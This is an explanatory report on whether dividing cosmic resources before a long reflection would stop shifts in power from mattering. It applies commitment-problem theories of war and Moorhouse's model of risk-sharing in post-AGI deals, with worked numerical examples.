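# Dividing cosmic resources before a long reflection: would it stop later shifts in power from mattering?

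## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, deliberates before making irreversible decisions about the long-term future. Its advocates mostly have space settlement in mind, because whoever settles first may determine what happens to cosmic resources for billions of years. These resources are the matter and energy beyond Earth, from the Sun's output to the most distant galaxies still within reach. A long reflection therefore includes a pause, meaning an agreed delay in claiming and settling space.

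Several powers would have to maintain that pause, and they would grow at different speeds during it. A power that expects to fall behind has a reason to end the pause early, while it is still strong enough to get a good share. Advance division is one proposed remedy. Before the pause begins, the parties agree on the share of cosmic resources each will finally own, and then they deliberate. If the agreement holds, no party's share depends on how strong it becomes during the pause.

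### The long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill gave an early description of the idea in a January 2018 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation (Wiblin and Harris, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, 2018). He imagined a world that had cut the risk of extinction to almost nothing and had far more knowledge and technology than today's. Its people, perhaps ten billion of them, would spend tens of thousands of years working out what is valuable, and would not move to the stars in the meantime.

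MacAskill wanted to delay expansion because people can be badly wrong about morality. Aristotle defended slavery despite thinking hard about ethics, and Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy, ranked the races by moral worth. People today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as appalling, and a civilisation that expanded now would carry those views with it. It would lose little by waiting. He likened tens of thousands of years, in a future that may last for billions, to the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career.

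Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave the idea a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, a commentary on the book, quotes the three phases he set out for humanity: reaching existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low; the long reflection; and achieving our potential. Nobody has settled how long the reflection should last. Suggestions collected in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Long reflection* range from Ord's "centuries (or more)", through tens of thousands of years in the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, to the million years MacAskill suggested in another interview. A longer reflection would leave more time for the balance of power to shift before it ends.

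If everyone expected the reflection to end in agreement, nobody would care much who owned what, since every owner would use its galaxies in the same way. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time might converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He also allowed that they might not, and imagined a compromise in which one part of civilisation pursues art and flourishing while another pursues pure bliss. The size of each part would matter in such a compromise, so a state that doubts its rivals will ever come to share its values has a stake in the division from the start of the reflection.

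### Why the pause is fragile

Unlike a person choosing a career, humanity consists of many parties who can each act alone. Ord raised this difficulty in a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*. He said the problem would not be so hard if there were only one party, but if one country holds off, others might run ahead. He was talking about technology in general, not space, and he advised against even trying to slow it down.

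Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), applied the same worry to the reflection itself. If a group believes it would gain more by exploring the galaxy first than by waiting for wiser decisions, then breaking the reflection is rational for that group, just as it may have been rational for the Allies to build nuclear weapons to deny them to the Axis. The more likely it seems that somebody will break the reflection, the less anyone can expect to gain from waiting, and the more attractive it becomes to go first. Stocker concluded that if everybody knew breaking the reflection was selfishly rational, everybody would also know that it had no chance of being completed.

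He considered two solutions and found neither satisfactory. The first was to set up institutions strong enough to stop every group from acting in its own interest. They would have to be authoritarian, and setting them up is the kind of momentous choice that people were supposed to reflect on first. The second was that powerful computers might do the reflecting in a few days, leaving little time for a race. But the race could take place while people built the computers.

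Stocker's argument has no numbers in it, so we can't use it to work out *when* breaking the pause is rational. A power that expects to lose very little by waiting, and that values what it might learn from the reflection, would surely do better to wait. Political scientists who study war have worked out where the threshold is.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so for any war there is some division of the disputed goods that both sides would have preferred to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that states sometimes fail to agree on such a division because of commitment problems. In a commitment problem, all sides would gain from an agreement, but one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. No court or police force has the power to make states keep their agreements.

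Preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, is the type most relevant to a pause. In Fearon's version, both states know the balance of power and how it will change, understand each other's motives, and want to avoid the costs of fighting. War can still break out. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the other is stronger, not because it expects the other to attack later.

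Fearon uses 1914 as an example. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. But everyone could foresee that a stronger Russia could push harder there and that Austria would have to accept it. Fearon thought such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In his view, this preventive logic made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he thought it hard to argue that it alone produced the First World War. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, by contrast, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

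The Balkans example can be adapted to a pause. The prize is now all the cosmic resources that two states could reach, with a total value of 1. State A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but by the end of the pause that probability will have fallen to 0.3. In a war at either date, each side would lose 0.1 of the prize. Each side cares only about its expected share.

| | Today | End of the pause |
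|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| What war is worth to A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| What war is worth to the rival | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shares for A that both sides prefer to war | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

A can get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by fighting now. If A waits, the rival will be able to get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by force, so the rival will concede at most 0.4 to keep the peace. Since 0.5 is more than 0.4, A fights. Both sides would do better than war if they split the prize today at, say, 0.55 for A and 0.45 for the rival. The rival would gladly promise A that split, but A has no reason to believe the promise, because 0.55 is more than the rival will concede when the pause is over.

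To get the general condition, write p for A's chance of winning today and q for its chance at the end of the pause, and let a and r be the costs of war to A and to the rival. Fighting today is worth p − a to A. The most the rival will later concede is q + r. A therefore fights when p − a > q + r, which is the same as

p − q > a + r.

A fights when the fall in its odds exceeds the combined costs of war. In the example, its odds fall by 0.3 and the costs total 0.2, so A fights. If A's odds had fallen only to 0.45, the rival could credibly have conceded up to 0.55, and a peaceful pause would have been possible.

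It would have been merely possible, because the condition assumes a generous rival that later gives up as much as it would without fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising state instead leaves the other just enough to prevent a war. A would then end up with 0.2 in the example, and without some compensation along the way, A would have reason to fight over any decline.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that a more general version of this inequality explains several kinds of conflict, among them coups and long civil wars as well as preventive war. All of them have the same features. The parties cannot commit themselves to future divisions; each can use some form of power to secure an expected share; using it destroys part of what there is to share; and the amounts that the parties could secure change over time. Let M be what the rising party could secure by force,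 N what the declining party could secure, B the total value and δ the weight that the parties give to the next period relative to the present one. Bargaining breaks down if

δM(next period) − M(now) > B − [M(now) + N(now)].

The left side is the shift in power. The right side is the surplus, which is what remains of the total after each party gets the least it would accept instead of fighting. With the figures above and the future counted in full, the rival's return from war rises by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6. The surplus is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the shift is too large.

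This reasoning applies even if A doesn't invade anybody. A could break the pause by sending out settlers or machines before its rival does, and "war" in the table would then stand for a race. A's losses would include whatever the race wastes and the wisdom it gives up by acting before the reflection is over. Stocker's comparison is relevant again here, because the more a state values the reflection for its own sake, the more it loses by breaking it, and the larger the decline it will accept.

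A race adds another danger, the advantage of moving first. Fearon compared it to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a shoot-out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If the gap between a state's odds of winning when it strikes first and when it strikes second exceeds the combined costs of war, no peaceful agreement can sustain itself. Expecting to deal with each other again doesn't help, because the loser does not get another round. Space settlement could be final in the same way. Fin Moorhouse's *Space governance*, published by 80,000 Hours, describes small, fast probes that copy themselves on arrival. A brief burst of launches might settle most of the places that will ever be settled, and it could be very hard to undo.

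Any estimate of how far the odds might move during a pause is a guess. Over ten thousand years, a fall of 0.3 would be unremarkable, since states have risen and disappeared in a small fraction of that time. Some writers expect large shifts well before a pause could begin. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for example, applies Fearon's analysis to the run-up to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious of his two causes of war.

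### Why payments during the pause fall short

In many disputes, a rising state can avoid war by paying the declining state while power shifts. If the disputed territory yields an income, the rising state can hand over all of that income for a while, and the declining state accepts a worse position later in exchange. But as Powell points out, the most that one party can give the other in any period is everything there is to divide in that period.

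Suppose that a fraction s of the total value arrives during the pause and the rest afterwards. The rival's best credible offer is to give A the whole of s and then 0.4 of the remainder. That satisfies A if

s + 0.4(1 − s) ≥ 0.5,

which means that s must be at least one sixth. A pause yields nothing like a sixth of the value of the reachable universe. The parties have agreed to leave cosmic resources alone, so they have little to pay with except what Earth produces, and less than a billionth of the Sun's power even reaches Earth, a figure Moorhouse gives in another connection. The Sun is one star among all those at stake.

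During the pause, a slow decline in one side's power is hardly safer than a sudden one. Powell's result concerns shifts in power that are large and *rapid*. When income flows steadily, a gradual shift leaves time to compensate the declining side. During the pause, the parties have almost nothing to compensate it with, so a loss of strength spread over 10,000 years matters about as much to a patient state as one that happens overnight.

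Impatience changes the result. A government that cares mainly about the next few decades would value payments during the pause highly and distant galaxies hardly at all. Moorhouse thinks nations tend to be impatient in this way, because any one nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to last long enough to benefit. Impatience also matters in Fearon's model. If a rival's chance of winning a war rises from 0.4 to 0.7 between the first period and the second, and the declining state would lose a tenth of one period's value by fighting, it attacks only if it values each period at more than about 0.6 of the one before. An impatient state is therefore less of a threat to the pause, but it also has little reason to want a long reflection. The states that would join one for its stated purpose are patient, which makes them the hardest to win over with present goods.

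Fearon mentions another solution, which is for the rising state to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this by allowing one another compensating gains of territory. Protecting a pause this way would require the parties to keep their economies and science growing in step for thousands of years, which would take far more intrusive supervision than enforcing a ban on settlement.

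### Fixing the shares first

The only thing the rival can offer A that is valuable enough is a claim on the cosmic resources themselves. The proposal is therefore that the parties negotiate their final shares before the pause, while the balance of power is still what it is today. They deliberate during the pause, and when it ends, each takes its agreed share, which it may use, trade or leave untouched.

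At the start, the parties exchange title, a recognised claim to a resource. They take possession, meaning physical control, only after the pause. In the example, title to 0.55 of the prize gives A more than the 0.5 it could expect from war. As long as both sides honour the titles, A loses nothing when its odds of winning a war fall from 0.6 to 0.3, so its reason for breaking the pause is gone. The bargain may also be easier to reach early, if the parties do not yet know which of them will gain power.

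But an advance division is a promise about the future, and the rival will still be able to get 0.6 by force when the pause ends. The proposal therefore needs a reason why titles would bind a party that has become strong enough to ignore them.

### Ownership, use and timing

An advance division determines only who owns a resource, not what the owner does with it or when settlement starts. The phrase "dividing up space" runs these three decisions together, so it sounds like what a long reflection is supposed to postpone.

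Each decision can be made without the others. A state could own a galaxy for a million years without ever sending a probe there. The parties could ban a particular use everywhere, such as a weapon they all fear, without deciding who owns which galaxies. They could also agree only on when settlement may begin. MacAskill's original description of the long reflection comes close to this last option, in which nobody settles the stars for tens of thousands of years and their ownership stays undecided. Such a pause leaves all of the resources for A and its rival to fight over.

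The proposal partly conflicts with the purpose of the reflection, because MacAskill wanted as little as possible to be settled beforehand. Fixing the owners settles whose views count and how much, though it formally leaves the uses open, since owners may change their minds during the pause about what their shares are for.

### Who has suggested it

MacAskill sketched a division in 2018 on Lucas Perry's AI Alignment Podcast, in a passage that *Quotes about the long reflection* reproduces. He suggested giving each of the roughly ten billion people alive a ten-billionth of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies by his rough figures, and letting them trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good. He wondered whether anyone could enforce the division far into the future, and said there were some arguments that it could be done. He also doubted that this was the best procedure, because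 if there is a correct answer in ethics, many of the owners might miss it.

His version gives equal shares to individuals rather than to powers, so the shares do not depend on anyone's military strength. He brought it up as one way to set up a reflection among people who disagree, and did not connect it to the danger that a declining power might break the pause.

Moorhouse comes closer to that connection in his profile for 80,000 Hours. He favours a period of reflection before irreversible projects in space, and warns that groups who rush to settle independently could make it much harder for humanity to agree on one. But he doubts that delay is enough on its own, because it may require more agreement among states and companies than anyone can get. He suggests working out in advance how to allocate property or resolve disputes over it, since a lack of clear rules could set off a race to grab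 whatever is within reach. He lists whether to make rules now about who can own regions far beyond the solar system as an open research question, and does not specify what share anyone should get. He also takes seriously the objections that later events may cancel the effects of any early agreement and that people may have better ideas later.

None of the existing space law that Moorhouse reviews allots shares to anyone before they arrive. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, forbids "national appropriation" of outer space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means, but the treaty doesn't define the term or make clear whether companies may take resources. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared such resources the common heritage of mankind and called for an international regime to govern their exploitation once it was about to become feasible. No major spacefaring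 nation has ratified it. The United States passed a law in 2015 that provides for private property rights in space for its citizens and companies, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed their own laws to attract or protect space mining. A treaty that assigned galaxies to states would probably have to amend Article II or use a form of title that does not count as national appropriation.

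## Why might rivals agree before they know who will be stronger?

Dividing cosmic resources in advance can work as insurance. While neither of two rivals knows which will become stronger, each may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble between nearly everything and nearly nothing. Once one has pulled ahead, it no longer needs the insurance and has little reason to share.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argued that groups with different values who compete for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. He thought the reachable universe would be easiest to divide before anyone launches the first self-copying probes, partly for practical reasons. If the factions first spread across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, messages from its most distant regions would take 55 million years to reach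 a congress at its centre.

Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on space governance, has since turned the insurance argument into a model in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Forethought, the research organisation where he works, published the paper. It covers deals made before or early in an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress in AI. Moorhouse expects that period to reveal who will dominate, but the mathematics would be the same if economic growth or war revealed it instead.

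### Two powers and 10,000 units

Sharing a risk can help both sides even when it adds nothing to the total. In Moorhouse's simplest example, A will end up with 100 units of wealth and B with 25, or the other way round, with equal chances. Either side gets a utility of √r from r units, so each extra unit is worth less the more they already have. Without a deal, each expects a utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to split the total evenly whatever happens, each gets 62.5 units, which has a utility of about 7.91. Each receives 62.5 units on average with or without the deal, so the gain comes entirely from removing the risk.

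The main model has higher stakes. Two powers, which Moorhouse takes to be the United States and China, both know that without a deal one of them will achieve a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Each controls 10 units of resources today. The winner will control 10,000 and the loser will keep 1. Both powers agree that the United States will win with probability p and China with probability 1 − p.

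Both powers value each tenfold increase in resources equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of r units is therefore log₁₀ r. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the United States expects a utility of 4p from the contest and China expects 4(1 − p).

The next step is to find each side's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that it values exactly as much as the gamble. For the United States this is the number of units whose logarithm is 4p:

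CE(US) = 10^(4p) and CE(China) = 10^(4(1 − p)).

At even odds, both come to 10², or 100 units. Each power would therefore accept anything above 100 guaranteed units instead of a 50% chance of 10,000. Together they need only 200 units to be willing to sign, and the surplus is the other 9,800. In general,

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other would accept | Surplus as share of total |
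|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

As long as neither side is certain to win, some division is better for both than a contest, but fewer divisions are acceptable to both as the odds become more lopsided. At even odds, both sides would accept any division that gives each at least 1% of the total. If one side has a 99% chance of winning, it would accept no less than 91%.

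If a state really valued resources logarithmically, it would accept half of them even with a 90% chance of winning everything. A power prefers 5,000 guaranteed units to the contest if log₁₀ 5,000 ≥ 4p, where p is its chance of winning. Since log₁₀ 5,000 is about 3.7, this is true until p exceeds about 92.5%. The same limit applies to the other side, so both accept equal shares whenever p is between about 8% and 92%.

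### Why the surplus shrinks with waiting

Economists have long known that information can spoil insurance. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community of identical people who own claims to next year's corn and do not know whether the harvest will be good or bad. A person who secretly learned the answer could make a large profit by trading on it. If everybody learned it at once, prices would change but each person would end up with the same amount of corn, so the community should pay nothing for the news.

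Public news can harm people who face opposite risks and could otherwise have insured one another. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, proved that better information makes everyone worse off in an economy whose total demand matches that of an imaginary consumer who owns all its wealth.

Moorhouse applies the same reasoning to the two powers. Nobody can know today which way tomorrow's news will move the odds, because if both sides expected p to be higher tomorrow, they would already have raised their estimate today. The best forecast of tomorrow's p is therefore today's p, which makes p what mathematicians call a martingale.

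The surplus, however, falls more when the odds become less even than it rises when they become more even by the same amount. Suppose the leader's chance, p, is 0.8 today and is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9 next year. The surplus is now 84.1% of the total. If p moves to 0.7, the surplus rises by about 9 points to 93.5%, but if p moves to 0.9, it falls by about 24 points to 60.2%. On average, next year's surplus is 76.8%. The same asymmetry holds at any starting odds because the graph of the surplus against p bends downwards everywhere. Moorhouse concludes that the expected surplus can only fall with time, whatever the starting odds.

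Moorhouse argues that the stronger side, rather than the weaker, has a reason to hold out, even though luck could improve the weaker side's position before it has to bargain. Suppose each side always gets the least it would accept plus half the surplus. With odds of 0.8, the leader gets 5,789 units if they settle today. If they wait, it gets either 5,308 or 6,989, an average of 6,148. Even allowing for its dislike of risk, the leader values waiting as much as a guaranteed 6,091 units, which is more than it gets by settling today.

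In an example calculated here from Moorhouse's formulas, the weaker side gets 4,211 units today. Waiting would bring it either 4,692 or 3,011, and it values that gamble at only 3,759. It can therefore persuade the leader to settle early by accepting a smaller share. Any deal today that gives the leader between 6,091 and 6,241 units is better for both sides than waiting.

That leaves a gap of only 150 units, although the average surplus has fallen by 724. The larger figure overstates the parties' loss from this delay. If they still reach a deal next year, they will still divide 10,000 units and will lose only certainty about the terms. The loss becomes large when the delay lasts until somebody has won, because the loser then has nothing to offer in exchange for a share.

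How much extra the leader must get to settle early also depends on how the two sides would otherwise split the surplus. They might split it equally, but Tomasik uses the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution, which chooses the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility over having no deal. At odds of 0.8 in Moorhouse's model, this gives the leader about 78% of everything immediately, because the weaker side has far more to fear if the talks fail. The leader then needs nothing extra to settle early, because its share next year would average about the same and be less certain.

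During a pause, the danger comes from states that expect to decline. The model can represent such states even though its martingale assumption rules out predictable changes in p, because p is the chance of eventually winning and already reflects any decline that everyone foresees. But the model leaves out the option to attack before the decline happens.

Suppose state A can attack now, when its chance of winning a war is 0.6, or wait through a pause during which that chance will fall to 0.3. Both states have the stakes and logarithmic utility of Moorhouse's model, and fighting has no other costs. Attacking now is worth about 251 units to A. At the end of the pause, the rival would concede up to 9,369 units to avoid a war, so a generous rival could easily make a peaceful pause worthwhile for A. But if the rival acts like the rising state in Fearon's model and leaves A just enough to prevent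 war, A gets about 16 units and does better to attack now. So even if both states are extremely cautious, they still need to settle the shares before the pause.

Waiting has benefits too, because people who know more make better decisions. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, call this the Blackwell effect and weigh it against the loss of insurance, which they call the Hirshleifer effect. Dividing resources early but deciding later how to use them is meant to preserve the insurance while still letting parties make better-informed decisions. It can't fully do both, since a party may also learn during the pause how much it wanted the resources it gave up.

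### Agreement behind a partial veil

An early deal resembles the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in political philosophy in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if they maximise expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utility. John Rawls argued in 1971 that they would instead use maximin, choosing the arrangement whose worst position is as good as possible. If two powers have the same logarithmic utility function and equal weight, both rules give them equal shares.

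Moorhouse suggests that real rivals come closer to this situation the less they know about who will win. Neither can tailor the terms to its later position, so each wants terms it could tolerate whether it ends up stronger or weaker. Once they know their positions, the terms depend on what each could get without a deal. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* presents this as a further reason to settle early, alongside the shrinking surplus. It also gives reasons an outsider might share. A world under one autocrat would be stuck with that autocrat's values, whereas two systems could at least compete and engage in moral trade, an exchange between parties with different values that leaves each better off by its own values.

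Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, draws the contrast more strongly, claiming that deals made in ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. This is true at even odds, but the claim weakens quickly as the odds shift, because the parties can know who is likely to win without knowing who will. In Moorhouse's model, Nash's solution gives the leader a share close to its chance of winning, about 78% when that chance is 80% and 88% when it is 90%. Tomasik thinks bargains of this sort inevitably give more to those with more power, even if that offends our sense of fairness.

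Moorhouse calls the veil partial for this reason. He also notes that philosophers dispute whether Harsanyi's result supports utilitarianism if there is no way to compare one person's utility with another's. The two powers also represent fewer interests than the people in Harsanyi's thought experiment, who might turn out to be anyone. The United States and China know they will not turn out to be Brazil or Nigeria, and the model divides all 10,000 units between the two of them.

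The comparison with a veil also suggests that, instead of signing early, people could wait to see who wins and then share as they would have agreed to beforehand. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposed that some agents might do this. The commenter compared it to an insurance company that pays everyone whose house burned down and collects a little from everyone else, although nobody had bought a policy. They were not sure that all agents would have learned to act this way in time, and still favoured advance deals where these would reduce conflict. If we already doubt that the winner would keep a bargain it had signed, we have more reason to doubt that it would keep one it never made.

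### How much depends on aversion to risk

The 98% surplus depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. The first row of the next table gives Moorhouse's results, and the other two are this report's own calculations, using his model with different utility functions. A power with square-root utility is less averse to risk than one with logarithmic utility. A power with linear utility is neutral about risk, because twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much to it.

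| Utility of r units | Surplus at even odds | Surplus at 0.90 | Odds at which both accept equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ r | 98% | 60% | 8% to 92% |
| √r | 49% | 18% | 30% to 70% |
| r | none | none | 50% |

With linear utility, a power with a 70% chance of winning will not accept less than about 70% of the resources, and its rival will not accept less than about 30%. These minimums use up all the resources, and the loser's single unit makes them exceed the total by one unit. Since there is no surplus at any odds, the timing argument fails too, and neither power gains by agreeing early. Tomasik likewise concluded that risk-neutral rivals whose aims have nothing in common are indifferent between dividing the universe in proportion to their odds and fighting for all of it.

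Destructive fighting restores the surplus. If the contest would destroy a fifth of the resources, the winner gets only 8,000 units, so the two linear powers can share about 2,000 more by avoiding it. This is the kind of surplus in Fearon's account of war, and its size doesn't depend on each side's odds of winning. *Law-Following AI 3* makes the related argument that a race to build AGI can leave both nations worse off by sacrificing safety, so they could gain by agreeing not to race and splitting the economic benefits. It mentions space colonisation as another possible subject for such agreements.

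Linear powers can also gain from a deal if they want different things. One group in Tomasik's essay needs planets for their iron and carbon, while another needs stars for their energy, so each can give up what it values less.

Rivals might also agree because they share some goals. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who each care most about simulations of themselves but also value some common good, a thousand times less per unit. If everyone spends everything on the common good, each person gets a million times as much of it as they would have had of their own simulations, and ends up a thousand times better off. With only two equally matched powers, pooling just doubles what each could spend alone, so it benefits both only if each values the common good more than half as much per unit as its private aims.

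Rivals can make trades of this kind even if they know who will win, as long as both still have something to trade. In this model, that still means trading before one of them has everything.

Only one side needs to be cautious for a deal to be possible. At even odds, a linear power would accept no less than 5,000 units and a logarithmic rival would accept as few as 100, so nearly half the total is left to divide between them. The linear power in effect insures its rival against losing, and keeps at least half of the resources. A party is harder to satisfy if doubling its resources would more than double their value to it. Tomasik's example is an agent that wants to turn all available matter into one enormous happy brain, and believes that the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Half the matter would give it only a quarter of the value, so it would rather take a 50% chance of getting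 it all. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

It is hard to say which row of the table real states belong in. Tomasik points out that many people would be satisfied with very little on a cosmic scale, such as their own survival or humanity's. A state that mainly wants its citizens to live well might get almost everything it wants from a few solar systems, and would be foolish to gamble them for a thousand galaxies. But some of those with the strongest interest in a long reflection want to create as many good lives as possible. For them, the second galaxy may be worth as much as the first, so the insurance argument is weakest.

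The result is also sensitive to how badly the loser fares. If the loser kept 1,000 units in Moorhouse's model instead of 1, each side would need about 3,162 units to agree at even odds, and the surplus would fall from 98% to 37%. States therefore have less reason to agree in advance if they expect even a total victor to leave them a comfortable minority share, while those that expect to lose everything should accept almost any terms. A chance of stalemate has a smaller effect. If the loser again kept 1 unit, but there were a 50% chance that neither side would win and the two would share equally anyway, the surplus would still be 86%.

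### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Moorhouse assumes that both powers agree on p. Real rivals often don't, and their estimates of their own chances may add up to much more than 100%. If each is 70% sure of winning, each needs at least 631 units to agree, and meeting both demands still leaves 87% of the total. Two powers with logarithmic utility can therefore be very overconfident and still agree on a split.

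Rivals cannot agree on a split if each is more than about 92.5% sure of winning, because each then wants more than half of the 10,000 units. At 95% each, they want at least 6,310 units apiece, or about 12,600 in total. (Both results are calculated here from Moorhouse's model and do not appear in his paper.) If only one side is 95% sure, a deal is still possible as long as the other is no more than about 89% sure.

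If rivals value resources linearly and fighting would destroy nothing, the slightest overconfidence makes a deal impossible. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the resources, two equally confident rivals can still agree as long as each puts its chance of winning at no more than 62.5%.

Tomasik considers mistaken confidence as one reason compromise is less common than his argument implies. Two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows, taking 50 each, and avoid injury, yet seals fight. Perhaps estimating the odds is harder than fighting to find out, or the two sides estimate them differently. He adds that each may also have a reason to deceive the other about its strength.

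Secrets can make agreement harder. A state that knows its weapons programme has failed will be eager to sign and will want to hide why, while one that has secretly made a breakthrough will hold out for more. Each side may therefore take the other's eagerness as a sign of weakness, and turn down terms it would have accepted if both had been equally ignorant.

*Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) studies this problem in a model of countries that insure one another against bad years. Any country can leave the arrangement and live on its own income. Each country receives some public news and some private news about its future income. A country with bad private news has a reason to pretend that the news is good, because it can then bargain as if it needed the others less.

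Better public information removes some opportunities for insurance in this model, as Hirshleifer would expect, but it also makes pretending harder. When private news is precise enough, the second effect is larger, so better public information improves risk sharing. Denderski and Stoltenberg applied the model to data from 70 countries and estimated that more disclosure by governments would bring gains ten times as large as those from better forecasts by the International Monetary Fund.

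Figures on risk sharing between countries don't transfer to cosmic resources, because countries share risks year after year, whereas cosmic resources might be divided only once. But private information can still hinder agreement, which qualifies the advice to sign before anyone learns more. Two powers that are equally ignorant should sign quickly. If each already knows things that the other doesn't, they may first need inspections or data exchanges to bring their estimates closer together, even though some of what they learn will reduce the gains from agreeing.

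Parties may also fail to imagine some possibilities. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, everyone knows what might happen and is unsure only which possibility will come true. *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness* gives examples in which people are unaware of some possibilities and public information benefits some people at others' expense. Such unawareness seems likely to matter for space settlement, where a new kind of engine or weapon could make one party's share much more useful than anyone had expected. A party might then benefit from waiting in ways that a single agreed probability cannot represent.

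Even where both sides agree on the odds and fear losing, the model explains only why they would sign, not why they would later comply. Suppose they choose equal shares at even odds, and one of them later becomes 95% sure that it could take everything. By the same calculation it used when deciding to sign, it would now need at least 6,310 units to refrain from trying, but the treaty gives it 5,000. Moorhouse accepts that a party confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to defect, and a reader who replied to Forethought's summary thought it dangerous to assume that the stronger side would honour such a deal.

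## What would be divided, and into what shares?

The 10,000 units in Moorhouse's model stand for everything the two powers could ever own. Almost all of that lies in galaxies that nobody could use for millions of years. A tiny part, such as the Sun's output and the asteroids, is close enough to make its owner stronger within decades. Dividing resources in advance suits the galaxies much better than the solar system. Even for the galaxies, the parties would have to choose a rule for setting their shares, and every rule would drive some of them away from the agreement.

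### How much is within reach

Space is expanding at an increasing rate, so nothing that leaves Earth now can ever catch up with the most distant galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that light sent today can reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Those are less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, but they still number about 20 billion and contain at least 10²¹ stars in total. That is two galaxies for each of ten billion people, far fewer than the thousand each in MacAskill's rough figures.

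The limit moves about one light year closer each year, which puts about three more galaxies out of reach. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives the loss as about 160 billion stars a year, which fits Ord's figure of three galaxies if an average galaxy has about 50 billion stars. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the loss at about one part in five billion a year, so a pause of 10,000 years would lose about two millionths of the total, and a pause of a million years about 0.02%.

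But all of that loss happens at the outer edge. A party whose share was the outermost million light years would lose everything during a million-year pause, so it would want to launch its probes immediately. Each party therefore needs a mixture of near and distant galaxies, so that they all lose about the same proportion of their shares by waiting.

In practice the limit is closer than 16.5 billion light years, because probes travel more slowly than light. The limit may also not exist, because Ord's calculation relies on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. He notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

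### Resources that add to present power

An advance division is supposed to make shifts in power harmless, but dividing some resources would itself shift power. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this problem with two states that repeatedly divide territory. In the simplest version, the same state proposes a division each round, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The territory a state holds in one round affects its chance of winning a war in the next.

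Suppose the states start with half the territory each and are equally likely to win a war. Both value each round at 0.9 of the one before, and a war would reduce the total payoff of the state that receives the proposals by half of what all the territory yields in one round. If territory has no effect on military strength, the proposer demands 55% and the other state accepts, because keeping 45% is worth exactly as much as going to war. The proposer cannot get more, so the shares never change again.

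If each state's chance of winning instead equals its share of the territory, the other state resists harder, since anything it gives up will weaken it. The proposer can demand only an extra 0.5% in the first round. But this makes the proposer slightly stronger, so it can take another 0.5% in the next round. The next slice is never worth a war to the other state, so after 100 rounds the proposer has everything.

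Fearon found that the outcome depends on how extra territory affects a state's chances of winning a war. If it adds little, the two states settle near an even split. If it adds a lot, the state that starts with more tends to end up with almost everything. And if a small gain would bring a sudden jump in strength, as control of the Golan Heights might, the other state may go to war at once rather than give up the territory.

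Sunlight and asteroids resemble the territory in this model. A state that collects more sunlight can run more factories and use them to build more collectors. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system, which might give it a billion times as much energy. Even a modest difference in growth rates would soon produce a large gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a plan for managing AI, gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese economy growing by 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years.

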